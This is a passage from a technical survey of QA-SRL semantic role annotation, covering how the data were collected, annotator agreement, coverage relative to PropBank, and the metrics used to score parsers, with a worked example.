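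The questions did best on core roles. On a stricter measure, they scored 90 for Arg0 and 87 for Arg1, against 83 and 78 for grammatical relations with all the extra rules. The advantage comes from sentences in which a participant is not the grammatical subject of its verb. In "two competing objectives", the objectives do the competing, but grammatically "competing" modifies "objectives". For such arguments, the network still wrote questions like "What competes with something?", where the question word is the subject. Michael and Zettlemoyer examined 31 doers of the verbs "compete", "conduct" and "connect" and found that only eight were ordinary subjects.

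The questions did less well on adjuncts, scoring 61 against 74 for grammatical relations. The comparison slightly favours grammatical relations, because the grammatical analysis in the test already had relations called "time" and "place", which are partly semantic. But the errors also reflect the weakness of "why" and "how". The program often grouped causes with purposes, because both answer "why" questions.

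The program also made errors because it did not distinguish between senses of a verb. PropBank gives each sense its own roles, so someone who settles with the tax authorities is an Arg0, while someone who settles into a new job is an Arg1. When Michael and Zettlemoyer supplied the correct sense for every verb, the overall score on the stricter measure rose from 82 to 84.

The program still depended partly on PropBank. Michael and Zettlemoyer chose λ by testing values on part of PropBank with the labels visible, wrote the word lists using its guidelines, and took the arguments from its annotation. But none of this gave the program the roles of a particular verb. It found most of the core roles using questions from a network trained on crowd workers' questions.

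Pyatkin, Roit and colleagues (2021), in *Asking It All*, worked in the opposite direction, looking for one standard question for each PropBank role. They matched 543,000 arguments that had both a PropBank label and a QA-SRL question, mostly automatically, and found no errors in 93% of a sample of 200. They simplified the questions as Michael and Zettlemoyer had done, which left several candidates per role. For the place where someone wins, these included "Where does something win?" and "What does someone win at?" The second is a poor choice because it doesn't suit "in Texas" and could also ask for the contest. Pyatkin and colleagues gave each candidate to a question-answering program and kept the one it most often found the right argument with.

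A second program then adapted the standard question to a sentence, for example by filling in names. Pyatkin and colleagues asked people to match 1,210 of the resulting questions to PropBank's descriptions of the roles. They picked the intended role 72% of the time overall, 81% when the sentence contained a grammatically linked argument with that role, and 64% when it did not. A simpler system, which learned to turn a role's description directly into a question, tended to produce questions about whatever was in the sentence. If a sentence mentioned only the thing given, it produced "What was given?" for the giver and the recipient too.

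So a single question can serve fairly well as the standard name of a role, at least for core roles that the sentence expresses. But Pyatkin and colleagues took the list of roles from PropBank. Michael suggests, as a possible next step, giving their system roles that a program has worked out from questions, which would remove the need for PropBank's list.

Neither project connects the roles of different verbs. In the earlier example, Jerry sells Chuck a car. "Jerry" is the answer to "Who sold something?" and, when the writer uses "buy" instead, to "Who did someone buy something from?" QA-SRL doesn't record that these answers fill the same role in the same kind of event. FrameNet does, by labelling Jerry the Seller with either verb. PropBank has the same gap as QA-SRL for its higher-numbered roles, so on this point QA-SRL loses something compared with FrameNet but little compared with PropBank.

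### Three ways to collect the questions

Researchers have collected QA-SRL questions for English verbs on three main occasions, using a different procedure each time. In 2015, He and colleagues hired ten part-time freelancers with no linguistic expertise and paid them $10 an hour. Candidates worked through a short tutorial and about ten sample sentences, and those who understood English and the task well were hired. This screening usually took less than two hours, whereas He and colleagues report that UCCA annotators needed 30 to 40 hours of training. The instructions were five pages long. One person annotated each verb, and annotation took an average of six minutes per sentence for Wikipedia and nine for newswire.

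The freelancers made some mistakes that linguists would probably have avoided. In one sentence, Mr. Gorbachev "badly needs a diversion" from economic and ethnic troubles at home. A freelancer asked "What does someone need something from?" and gave those troubles as the answer. But the phrase with "from" belongs to "diversion", not to "needs". PropBank annotators could hardly make this mistake, because linguists had already marked the grammatical structure of each sentence in the Penn Treebank.

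To collect far more data, FitzGerald and colleagues turned in 2018 to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. One worker wrote questions and answers for each verb, and was paid more for each additional question. Two other workers, the validators, then independently answered each question or marked it as invalid, and the researchers kept only the questions that both accepted. The researchers did not train the workers. They relied on the auto-completing menu, and workers lost access to the task if they wrote too few questions or if validators rejected more than 15% of them.

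In nine days, 1,165 workers wrote 299,308 questions, of which 265,140 (89%) passed validation. The total cost was $43,647, or 32.7 cents per verb, compared with about 50 cents in 2015.

Two years later, Roit and colleagues tried to repeat the 2018 procedure on new text and found that the workers missed too much. They went back to choosing and training people, but still recruited them on Mechanical Turk. They opened a first round to everyone, then asked workers who did reasonably well to read a short guide. These workers annotated two practice rounds of 15 verbs each and received feedback by email on their errors and missed arguments. Training took about two paid hours per worker and half an hour of a trainer's time. Roit and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 11.

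They also changed the procedure so that two workers annotated each verb separately and a third, the consolidator, compared their versions, corrected the answers and removed duplicates. This resembles PropBank's procedure, in which two people annotate and an expert settles the differences, but the consolidator was another crowd worker.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 10 screened freelancers | 1,165 untrained crowd workers | 11 trained crowd workers |
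| People per verb | one | one writer, two validators | two writers, one consolidator |
| Text | newswire, Wikipedia | Wikipedia, Wikinews, science textbooks | Wikipedia, Wikinews |
| Sentences | about 3,200 | 64,018 | 2,000 |
| Verbs | about 7,800 | 133,479 | not comparable |
| Questions per verb | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Cost per verb | 45–58 cents | 32.7 cents | 54.2 cents |

The 2020 procedure costs more than the 2018 one, but roughly the same as a more careful version that FitzGerald and colleagues ran, with extra validators, on about 5,200 sentences. That version cost about 51 cents per verb and yielded 2.3 valid questions per verb. The 2020 procedure, which uses two trained writers and a consolidator, found 25% more.

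Koshorek and colleagues tested another way to save money, which was to choose which examples to annotate. They simulated this with sentences from the 2018 corpus. At each step, their program tried five random candidates and kept the one that most improved a model that finds arguments. Real annotators could not do this, because the program needs the correct answers first, so the experiment should show about the most that selection could achieve. It improved the model's score by at most 9% over random selection, and by less than 5% once the model had been trained on more than a few hundred examples. Choosing the longest sentences usually worked at least as well.

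### Whether annotators agree with one another

Ordinary speakers relying only on intuition might write quite different things about the same verb. He et al. had five people annotate the same 208 sentences. They counted two question-answer pairs as the same if the question words matched (treating "who" and "what" as one word) and the answers overlapped. One person working alone found about 80% of the pairs that at least two of the five had written.

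The 2018 validators agreed 90.9% of the time on whether a question was valid, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance, was only 0.51. The figures differ because validators accepted almost 90% of all questions. Two people accepting questions at random at that rate would agree about 81% of the time, which left little room to do better than chance. Agreement on the answers was more impressive, since an answer matched another person's answer to the same question word for word 75% of the time.

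Roit and colleagues again measured agreement with F1, here the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If one person's annotation is the reference, precision is the percentage of the other person's answers that appear in it, and recall is the percentage of the reference answers that the other person found. Agreement between two trained workers was 79.8 F1. Agreement between the consolidated versions from two separate teams of three was 84.1, so consolidation made the results more consistent.

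PropBank's annotators agreed somewhat more. Palmer and colleagues reported 84% agreement on both the marked phrases and their role labels, which corresponds to an F1 of about 89. But unlike QA-SRL workers, PropBank's annotators had the advantage of choosing phrases from a finished grammatical analysis and starting by correcting the output of a program that had achieved 83% accuracy in a pilot.

When Roit and colleagues also required the questions to have matching forms, agreement between the workers fell to 67.8. They attribute most of this drop to the test, which rejects many pairs of questions that mean the same thing. When they compared a sample of their data by hand with an expert annotation, every correct answer had a question that expressed the right role. The workers therefore disagreed mostly about wording and which arguments to include.

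### Coverage compared with PropBank

Comparing QA-SRL with PropBank directly tests whether the questions cover what a role inventory would. He and colleagues made this comparison for their newswire annotations in 2015, and Roit and colleagues repeated it for both datasets on the same 200 newspaper sentences. Precision here is the percentage of QA-SRL answers that match a PropBank argument, and recall is the percentage of PropBank arguments that match a QA-SRL answer.

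| Arguments | 2015 precision | 2015 recall | 2020 precision | 2020 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7 | 86.6 | 73.3 | 93.0 |
| Core | 86.6 | 90.4 | 87.3 | 94.8 |
| Adjuncts | 59.7 | 64.7 | 43.4 | 85.9 |

He et al. had obtained almost the same figures for their own data on the full 1,241 sentences (81.4 for precision and 86.3 for recall over all arguments). Both comparisons leave out PropBank's labels for negation, modal verbs and connecting words such as "however". QA-SRL records negation and modal verbs in the question itself, as in "Who didn't appear to do something?"

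In 2020, the trained workers found 95% of PropBank's core arguments and 86% of its adjuncts. In 2015, the freelancers had done nearly as well on core arguments but had missed over a third of the adjuncts. He and colleagues name neglected adverbial phrases as a major cause.

Measured against PropBank, precision on adjuncts is low, and it is lower for the better-trained workers, since more than half of the adjuncts they marked have no match there. To see how many such mismatches were real errors, Roit and colleagues examined 100 arguments that their workers had marked but that were missing from PropBank. Only 32 were wrong or incomplete, and most of the others were valid implicit arguments, which PropBank leaves out. If 68% of all the mismatches were correct, precision over all arguments would be about 91%.

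Roit and colleagues estimate on this basis that their data contain about 15% more valid arguments than PropBank. The estimate depends on a small sample and on the judgement of the procedure's designers. On the same sentences, the 2020 workers wrote 1,593 question-answer pairs and the 2015 freelancers wrote 1,315. Of the 278 additional pairs, 268 concern adjuncts. Training therefore added few pairs about who did what to whom, which the freelancers had already covered, and many about when, where, why and how.

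### Coverage compared with what experts can find

PropBank does not record implicit arguments, so it cannot be used to count how many the workers missed. To measure this, both teams built their own reference sets by pooling several people's annotations of 100 verbs.

FitzGerald and colleagues combined three annotations of the same verbs: the 2015 freelancers' version, a new one from their crowd workers, and their own, which aimed to be complete. After removing bad questions, they measured each group against the combined set. The 2015 data had 97.5% precision and 86.6% recall. The 2018 crowd was nearly as precise, at 95.7%, but its recall was only 72.4%.

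Some of that loss came from the validators, who threw out many good questions. When FitzGerald and colleagues put the rejected questions back in, recall rose to 85.4% and precision fell by less than a point, so the writers had done about as well as the freelancers. FitzGerald and colleagues kept the filter anyway and tried to fill the gaps by training a program on the data to propose more questions. It proposed 92,080, and each went to three validators. Half of them passed all three validators, which increased the number of valid questions in the training and development data by 20%. Roit and colleagues warn against using such questions to test other programs, because they favour programs similar to the one that proposed them.

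Roit and colleagues made a reference set by merging their workers' annotations with those in the validation-heavy subset of the 2018 data. Three of the researchers selected, corrected and added question-answer pairs without knowing where each came from. Counting matches by hand, they found a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 95.5% for the 2020 data, compared with a precision of 86.4% and a recall of 70.5% for the 2018 subset.

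The two tests measured the recall of the 2018 data at 72.4% and 70.5%, even though different people built the reference sets from different verbs. Untrained workers following that procedure therefore probably missed or lost more than a quarter of the arguments that could be found. The 95.5% for 2020 calls for more caution because the reference set included the 2020 workers' own annotations, so arguments that they and everyone else overlooked don't count against them. Blind selection guards against favouritism, but not against these omissions.

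The improvement is still large. A plausible explanation is that a second writer can find arguments that the first one missed, whereas a validator can only remove questions. If two people each missed a fifth of the arguments, independently of each other, together they would miss about one in 25. Real annotators tend to overlook the same difficult cases, so the gain will be smaller.

On this evidence, people without linguistic training can write correct role questions almost immediately, but they are much worse at finding all of them. The 2020 workers came close to expert coverage only when they were selected, received feedback from people who knew what a complete annotation looked like, and had a colleague annotate the same verb.

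### What QA-SRL discards and what it keeps

QA-SRL has no lists of roles or frame files, so it needs no lexicographers to write and maintain them. Its annotators also do not have to choose a verb sense or rely on a grammatical analysis of every sentence, as PropBank's did. The advantage is clearest when the subject matter changes. PropBank had to add many entries for medical records, but FitzGerald and colleagues used the same template for science textbooks as for Wikipedia and news. Workers wrote an average of 1.9 valid questions per verb for the textbooks and 2.1 for both Wikipedia and news.

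Working without a lexicon loses some information, such as verb sense. PropBank's annotators marked the sense of each verb and agreed on it 94% of the time. In QA-SRL, "What did someone leave?" can be about a room that someone walked out of or a bequest, and readers can tell which only from the answer and the sentence.

QA-SRL still uses a question template, and the template contains some theory. Michael describes it as a small fragment of English grammar that covers the questions. When the task is completely open, annotators tend to write whatever comes to mind first, which produces a convenience sample of the possible questions. The template limits the number of possible questions, so annotators can check which are still missing, using a menu that suggests unasked ones.

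Annotators also still follow short guidelines. Their rules on overlapping answers and on when to split an answer in two are decisions about what counts as an argument, and another team could have made them differently.

Finally, someone has to decide which words to ask about. He and colleagues picked out verbs using part-of-speech tags, labels such as "noun" and "verb" that linguists had assigned to the newswire text and a program had assigned to Wikipedia. Annotators could skip a verb if they couldn't think of a question, and they skipped 1.5% of the verbs in newswire and 3% in Wikipedia. He and colleagues had already removed questions and sentences of fewer than ten words. FitzGerald and colleagues added rules to exclude auxiliaries but keep "have" and "do" when they are main verbs, as in "The firm has a plan".

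Michael and Zettlemoyer called the restriction to English a challenge and recommended drawing on existing work on the grammars of many languages. Extending QA-SRL to a new language requires a question template written by someone who knows how that language forms questions, though not a lexicon of several thousand verb senses.

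## How QA-SRL output is scored

A score "on QA-SRL" can refer to either of two tasks. In the first, a program receives a sentence with a marked verb and has to produce all the question-answer pairs, as a human annotator would. In the second, it also receives a role question and only has to find the answer in the sentence. He et al. (2015) treated writing the questions and finding the answers as separate problems, but most later programs that annotate text with QA-SRL do both at once.

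A program that produces question-answer pairs can miss an argument, mark a phrase that isn't one, or ask the wrong question about the right phrase. A program that answers given questions can only pick the wrong words, because a human has already found the argument and asked about it. The two tasks also use different measures, so their scores are not comparable.

### Matching answer spans

Researchers usually score question-answer pairs by comparing the answers with the reference annotation first, then the questions. The simplest test for answers is exact match, which requires the predicted and reference spans to begin and end at the same words, so "1950" counts as wrong if the reference has "In 1950".

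FitzGerald and colleagues therefore also reported a looser measure that uses intersection over union (IOU), the number of words that two spans share divided by the number of words in either:

IOU(a, b) = |a ∩ b| / |a ∪ b|.

Identical spans have an IOU of 1, and spans that share no words have an IOU of 0. If one span lies inside the other, the IOU is the shorter length divided by the longer. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts a prediction that leaves out up to half of the reference words, or one that is up to twice as long as the reference.

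A single word can determine whether two short answers match. "1950" and "In 1950" have an IOU of exactly 0.5, so they match if the rule is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "more than 0.5". FitzGerald and colleagues give the first rule in a table and the second in their text.

When the human answer is long, a prediction can fail even if it contains the essential words. In the newswire sentence about Mr. Gorbachev, who "badly needs a diversion" from troubles at home, the human answer to "What does someone need?" includes the troubles and is 14 words long, so the prediction "a diversion" has an IOU of 2/14, or 0.14.

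Researchers have not settled on one IOU threshold. Roit and colleagues required at least 0.5 in 2020. Klein and colleagues lowered it to 0.3 that year for their work on nouns, and kept 0.3 in 2022 for a program that handles both verbs and nouns. *Explicating the Implicit* (2024) also used 0.3, for consistency with earlier published scores.

*Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* returned to a matching threshold of 0.5 in 2026, after a comparison with manually annotated data. Two ways of choosing the threshold, one of which maximised F1, gave 0.5 as the best balance between accepting wrong matches and rejecting right ones.

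Lowering the threshold can only raise the score of a given output, so scores from papers that use different thresholds may not be comparable. For example, Roit and colleagues report an unlabelled F1 of 63.7 for the parser of FitzGerald and colleagues on the 2020 test sentences, while the 2022 paper reports 68.3. The 2022 paper used a lower threshold and possibly a newer version of the parser, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the scoring.

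### From matching spans to a score

Several predicted spans may overlap the same reference span, and a scorer shouldn't give credit for all of them. Roit and colleagues prevent this with bipartite matching, which pairs as many matching predicted and reference spans as possible without using any span twice.

Without bipartite matching, the order of pairing would affect the result. Suppose prediction X matches both reference answers A and B, while prediction Y matches only A. A scorer that paired X with A first would leave Y without a partner. Bipartite matching pairs X with B and Y with A, so both predictions count. The 2026 work also weights each possible pair by its IOU, so that closer matches take priority.

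The spans then fall into three groups. True positives (TP) are the predicted spans with a partner, false positives (FP) are the predicted spans without one, and false negatives (FN) are the reference spans without one. The score has three parts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator in the last expression for F1 is the number of predicted spans plus the number of reference spans. Roit and colleagues call this measure unlabelled argument detection because it ignores the questions. A program that gave the right phrases but nonsensical questions could still get full marks.

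In 2018, FitzGerald and colleagues matched predicted spans to questions instead of to individual answers. If the reference answers to "Who might be arrested?" are "47 people" and "the councillor", a program that found only "47 people" would have full recall for this question under the 2018 rule, but only half under the 2020 rule.

Redundant predictions, such as the 2018 parser's "to reclining chairs" and "reclining chairs", need another rule. If the reference has one of them, both predictions match it but only one can be paired with it, so the other would count as a false positive. Roit and colleagues ignore the unpaired prediction. They also count a group of overlapping wrong predictions as one error. This adjustment is lenient on programs that make redundant predictions, because the redundancy doesn't lower their scores.

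### Deciding whether two questions mean the same

Labelled argument detection counts a matched answer only if its question also expresses the same role as the reference question, so the labelled score cannot exceed the unlabelled one.

QA-SRL questions are hard to score because a role usually has several correct questions, and Roit and colleagues describe recognising equivalent ones automatically as an unsolved problem. Researchers have tried several approximate tests.

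Exact match requires the program's question to be identical to the reference question. FitzGerald and colleagues also reported slot-level accuracy, the average share of the seven slots that a program fills correctly. "What was published?" and "What did someone publish?" agree on four of the seven slots, the question word and three empty slots. The second question would therefore score 57% against the first by slot-level accuracy and zero by exact match.

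**Partial match**, also from 2018, compares only the question word, the subject, the object and the last slot. It ignores the auxiliary, the form of the verb and the preposition. Questions that differ only in tense therefore match, but so can questions about different roles. For example, "Who called?" and "Who was called?" have the same four slots, though the first is about the caller and the second is about the person called.

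**STRICT-MATCH**, Roit and colleagues' 2020 rule, compares the question word, subject and object, and also requires the same negation, voice and modality. Modality means whether the question has a verb such as "should", "might" or "can", which affects whether the event is presented as fact. The voice requirement distinguishes the caller from the person called. The rule allows differences in tense, so it accepts "What was given to someone?" and "What has been given by someone?" as equivalent.

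STRICT-MATCH can still reject valid matches and accept wrong ones. It rejects the pair "What might contain something?" and "What contains something?", which two human annotators wrote for the same phrase. It also ignores prepositions, so it treats "What did something rise from?" and "What did something rise to?" as the same question. In the sentence about a company whose net income rose to $108.8 million from $90.5 million, a program could answer the first question with "$108.8 million" and still get credit.

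**Syntactic role matching** avoids some of these errors. In 2020 Klein and colleagues used the 2015 rules of He and colleagues to convert each question into a role, such as subject, object or a type of modifier, and counted two questions as equivalent if they had the same role. The test therefore treats active and passive questions about the thing published as equivalent. It also keeps the preposition, so it distinguishes "rise from" from "rise to". But it has the same weakness as those rules on verbs such as "divert".

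**Embedding similarity** does not rely on slots at all. The 2026 work needed such a test because its questions were in Hebrew, Russian and French, which have no seven-slot template. It uses a neural network trained to recognise paraphrases. The network turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a formula measures how closely two lists u and v point in the same direction:

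cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

A value of 1 means the same direction, and the test accepts two questions if the value is at least 0.78. To choose this threshold, annotators judged whether pairs of Hebrew questions meant the same, and the researchers compared their judgements with the result of every threshold from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. They chose the one with the highest value of

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5,

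a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision. At 0.78, the annotators agreed with 96% of the matches that the test accepted, but the test found only 70% of the pairs that they considered equivalent. It therefore rejects about three in ten correct questions. The researchers applied the Hebrew threshold to Russian and French without calibrating it again, though they did check that thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90 left the gap between the systems they compared almost unchanged.

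**Human validation** does not use reference questions. FitzGerald and colleagues had crowd workers validate their parser's questions in the same way as the human-written ones. A question counted as correct if at least five of six judges considered it valid. An answer counted as correct if its question was correct and at least one judge had selected the same span. The judges did not see the parser's answers, so a sensible answer with unusual boundaries could be marked wrong.

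Judges who review a program's output can credit it for arguments that the reference annotators missed. But this review costs money for every new program, and it measures only precision, because the judges can't report questions that the program failed to produce.

He et al. (2015) used a simpler form of human validation. Native speakers judged whether the first one, three or five questions that a program proposed for each verb were grammatical and answerable. Few verbs have five different answerable questions, so the share of the first five that pass tends to be low even for a good program.

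### One verb scored by hand

One sentence in the 2018 corpus begins "In 1950 Alan M. Turing published", followed by the title of his article and "in Mind", which names the journal. FitzGerald and colleagues show three reference question-answer pairs for "published". Suppose a program produces four pairs for the same verb.

| Reference question | Reference answer | Predicted question | Predicted answer | IOU |
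|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who published something? | Alan M. Turing | Who published something? | Turing | 1/3 |
| What was published? | "Computing machinery and intelligence" | What did someone publish? | "Computing machinery and intelligence" | 1 |
| When was something published? | In 1950 | When was something published? | 1950 | 1/2 |
| (none) | (none) | Where was something published? | in Mind | 0 |

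A reader would accept all four predictions. With a threshold of at least 0.5, however, only the title and "1950" match the reference. That gives two true positives, two false positives ("Turing" and "in Mind") and one false negative ("Alan M. Turing"):

precision = 2/4 = 50%

recall = 2/3 = 66.7%

unlabelled F1 = (2 × 2) / (4 + 3) = 57.1%

For the labelled score, STRICT-MATCH compares the questions of the two matched answers. The "when" questions are identical. The "what" questions differ in voice, and one has "someone" as its subject where the other has none, so the rule rejects the pair. One true positive remains:

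precision = 1/4 = 25%

recall = 1/3 = 33.3%

labelled F1 = (2 × 1) / (4 + 3) = 28.6%

The losses have three separate causes. The reference has no "where" question, so "in Mind" counts as an error although the sentence supports it. This alone would reduce a perfect score to 85.7%. The IOU threshold then rejects "Turing", which lowers the score to 57.1%, and STRICT-MATCH rejects the active question, which lowers it to 28.6%. The missing reference question lowers the score less than either of the other two because it creates only a false positive, while a rejected match creates both a false positive and a false negative.

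Other combinations of rules would give the same four pairs quite different scores.

| Rule | Predictions that count | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span, any question | title | 28.6% |
| IOU above 0.5, any question | title | 28.6% |
| IOU at least 0.5, any question | title, "1950" | 57.1% |
| IOU at least 0.3, any question | "Turing", title, "1950" | 85.7% |
| Exact span, exact question | none | 0% |
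| IOU at least 0.5, STRICT-MATCH | "1950" | 28.6% |
| IOU at least 0.3, same syntactic role | "Turing", title, "1950" | 85.7% |

Most verbs cause fewer problems than the one in this example. But the example shows why a labelled score is hard to interpret without knowing the matching rules, and why even the most lenient rules can't make up for an incomplete reference.

### Scoring answers to given questions

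If the program receives the question, the scorer has no questions to compare and no sets to match. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, used this version of the task with frozen and fine-tuned models. They scored it with token F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the words of the two answers. Precision is the share of the predicted words that are in the reference answer, and recall is the share of the reference words that are in the prediction. For a predicted span a and a reference span b,

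token F1 = 2|a ∩ b| / (|a| + |b|).

Token F1 gives partial credit for each answer, whereas the F1 of argument detection counts whole arguments as right or wrong. The token F1 for a test set is normally the average over its questions. For a single answer, token F1 equals 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), so an IOU of 0.5 corresponds to a token F1 of 67%, and an IOU of 1/3 to 50%.

For the Turing sentence, the program's answers to the three reference questions would have these scores:

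- "Turing" for "Alan M. Turing": 2 × 1 / (1 + 3) = 50%
- the full title: 100%
- "1950" for "In 1950": 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 66.7%

The average is 72.2%, compared with 57.1% and 28.6% for the same answers under argument detection. The fourth answer, "in Mind", is left out because nobody asked the question.

Partial credit also means that a poor program rarely scores zero. The Turing sentence has 27 words, and a program that answered every question with the whole sentence would have full recall and very low precision. Its average token F1 on the three questions would be about 20%, but it would score zero on argument detection with a threshold of 0.5. A token F1 of about 25% may therefore reflect very little ability to find arguments.

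Scores also depend on how the test is set up. Griffiths and Musolesi restricted predictions to the words of the sentence, so the model could not choose words from the question. They also left out examples whose answer appears more than once in the sentence, about 9% of the total. In the Turing sentence, this would remove "What can something be tested for?", because the answer, "intelligence", is also the last word of the article's title. This rule avoids uncertainty about which occurrence is meant, but it probably removes short answers more often than long ones, since long phrases rarely repeat.

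Their version of the task also gives each question a single answer span, although QA-SRL questions can have several. If the reference span for "Who might be arrested?" is "47 people", a program that answers "the councillor" scores zero, even though that answer is also correct.

He and colleagues used a more lenient measure in 2015, which this report calls answer-head accuracy. Their program chose one word for each question, and the answer counted as correct if that word was anywhere in the human answer. They trained the program to choose the answer's head, the word that links the rest of the answer to the sentence. In "Alan M. Turing" the head is "Turing", but the scorer would also have accepted "Alan" or "M." This measure avoids disputes about where an answer begins and ends. It would accept both "Turing" and "1950", as well as "diversion" in the Gorbachev sentence.

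Long answers are much easier to hit by chance under answer-head accuracy. In the Turing sentence, the human answer to "What did someone propose?" covers 11 of the 27 words, so a word chosen at random would be right 41% of the time. The answer to "Who published something?" has only three words, so a random word would be right 11% of the time. The measure shows whether a program has found roughly the right place in the sentence, but not whether it has found where the argument begins and ends.

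### How far automatic scores fall below human judgement

Roit and colleagues measured the error of their own metrics. They scored their 2020 annotation and a densely validated part of the 2018 corpus against the expert reference set of 100 verbs, first automatically and then after correcting the matching decisions by hand. They made a similar comparison for the 2018 parser on news text, but calculated the manual figures from a sample of 50 verbs.

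| What they scored | Unlabelled F1, automatic | Unlabelled F1, manual | Labelled F1, automatic | Labelled F1, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 annotation | 84.4 | 91.6 | 75.0 | 91.6 |
| 2018 annotation | 68.3 | 77.6 | 50.4 | 74.7 |
| 2018 parser | 70.1 | 75.5 | 52.6 | 72.8 |

The automatic unlabelled scores are five to nine points too low and the labelled scores 17 to 24 points too low, so most of the error in the labelled scores comes from how the questions are matched. In the 2020 annotation, every correct answer had a suitable question, so the whole drop from 84.4 to 75.0 was an artefact of STRICT-MATCH.

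The table suggests that the error in the automatic score varies, so it can distort comparisons between systems. The 2020 annotation is better than the 2018 one by both scores, but the automatic labelled score exaggerates the gap. The difference is 24.6 points by the automatic score and 16.9 by the manual one.

A looser threshold does not solve the problem. Klein and colleagues (2022) used an IOU threshold of 0.3, and the metric still reported many false errors. They examined 50 predictions for verbs that the metric had counted as wrong and judged 21 (42%) acceptable. Of 50 reference pairs counted as missed, 20 (40%) had a correct counterpart in the program's output. They estimated true precision at 87.0 rather than 76.2 and true recall at 78.6 rather than 62.4, which would raise the unlabelled F1 from 68.6 to about 83.

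Many of these cases arise because the program and the annotators divide up a sentence differently. For "Who pleaded something?", the reference had two answers, "Co-defendant" and "Daniel Spitler", while the program gave the single answer "Co-defendant Daniel Spitler". One-to-one matching can pair this answer with only one of the reference answers, so the other counts as missed. In another sentence, a company announces Daniel Ammann as its new president. The annotators asked one question about the man and another about the post, but the program asked "What did someone announce?" and put both in one answer.

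The results for nouns were somewhat different. Klein and colleagues judged 36% of the apparent precision errors for nouns to be acceptable, but only 16% of the apparent recall errors. Programs really do miss more of the arguments of nouns, many of which are implicit. In Klein and colleagues' 2020 comparison with NomBank, which applies PropBank's approach to nouns, the metric marked 128 arguments as missing from the QA-SRL-style annotation, but the annotators had found 21 of these, with boundaries that the IOU test rejected.

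The embedding test of 2026 makes similar errors. The researchers looked at 50 Hebrew predictions whose answers had matched the reference but whose questions had failed the similarity test, and sorted them into four groups:

| Reason for the failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The question was a paraphrase that the test did not recognise | 30% |
| The question was valid for the predicted answer but asked about a different argument from the reference | 20% |
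| The question used the wrong verb or the wrong form of it | 30% |
| The question asked about the wrong role | 20% |

The first two groups are acceptable, so only half of the rejected questions were wrong. A low labelled score under this test therefore comes partly from the metric rejecting acceptable questions and partly from the program's mistakes. A sample of 50 in one language gives only a rough idea of the proportions.

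Both checks looked only at cases that the metric had rejected. Klein and colleagues did not recheck the pairs it had accepted, where errors such as confusing "rise from" with "rise to" would be found. Their corrections could therefore only raise the scores, and the true figures may be a little lower than the corrected ones. For the embedding test, the calibration suggests that only about 4% of acceptances are wrong.

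### Human agreement as a practical ceiling

Even careful annotators disagree, so no program can be expected to reach 100%. A more realistic target is an F1 of 84.1, the agreement between separate teams of trained workers in 2020. A program with an unlabelled score of about 84 on the same kind of text, under the same rules, would agree with the reference as closely as a second team does.

The human ceiling is much lower for labelled scores. Agreement between trained workers was only 67.8 under STRICT-MATCH, and the 2020 annotation scored 75.0 against the expert set, even though the experts had built that set partly from it. A labelled score of around 70 would therefore be close to human performance, even if it looks poor. Unlabelled agreement was also lower for nouns, whose arguments annotators more often have to infer. Even with the looser threshold of 0.3, it was 67.2 between individual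 workers and 77.1 between teams.

A program could exceed these figures by learning the habits of the annotators who wrote the reference, such as whether they usually include a preposition in the answer. A score above them might therefore reflect those habits rather than more accurate identification of who did what to whom.

Disagreement between judges also limits the scores that human validation can give. When FitzGerald and colleagues sent questions that had already passed validation to new, more critical judges, the judges accepted them in only 86% of cases. A person's answer matched at least one other person's word for word 83.1% of the time when up to five others answered the same question. A program that chose its answers exactly as a person does would therefore fail the span test for about one valid question in six.

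## Asking language models to write the questions and answers

Researchers can give a language model the same task as a QA-SRL annotator and score the question-answer pairs it writes against a reference annotation. These tests are behavioural, meaning researchers judge only what the model writes.

Researchers can prepare a language model for QA-SRL in two ways. They can fine-tune it on thousands of annotated sentences, which turns it into a parser, a program built for this one job. Or they can describe the task in a prompt, usually with a few worked examples, and leave the model's weights unchanged. A prompted model has to rely on its earlier training and the prompt.

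### Parsers trained on QA-SRL data

The 2018 parser by FitzGerald and colleagues has two parts. The first predicts which spans of the sentence are arguments of the verb. The second, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time), writes a question for each chosen span by filling the seven slots in order.

In 2022 Klein and colleagues replaced both parts with one model. They fine-tuned a small version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another, on the 2018 corpus. The input is the sentence with markers around the predicate, and the output is a single string containing all the question-answer pairs. T5's design doesn't force it to follow the seven slots, but only 1.2% of the pairs it wrote broke the format.

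On verbs, the T5 parser was only slightly better than the 2018 parser at finding arguments, with an unlabelled F1 of 69.9 against 68.3. It was much better at writing questions about them, with a labelled F1 of 58.4 against 46.4.

Some of the score depended on the order of the question-answer pairs in training, which has nothing to do with roles. The pairs for a verb form a set, but a model has to write them in some order. Klein and colleagues' T5 model had an unlabelled F1 of 65.5 when trained on pairs in random order and 69.9 when trained on pairs sorted by question word.

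In 2024, Cattan and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger T5, with three billion weights. Its unlabelled F1 was 75.9 for verbs and 72.4 for nouns. That is still well below the 84.1 agreement between two teams of trained annotators, even though the parser was scored with a more lenient matching threshold.

Cattan and colleagues used their parser to look for factual errors in generated summaries. The parser split each summary into question-answer pairs, and people checked every pair against the source document. *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs to measure how much of a reference summary a generated one covers. Crowd workers wrote 8,652 pairs for 500 reference summaries of news articles, and other workers judged which pairs a generated summary conveyed. If the reference mentions that a British firm developed a vaccine, and the generated summary mentions only that the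 vaccine took 30 years to develop, the generated summary gets credit for what was developed but not for who developed it. Both projects use the pairs to compare two texts, and the scores measure the summaries rather than how well a model understands semantic roles.

### Hebrew, Russian and French

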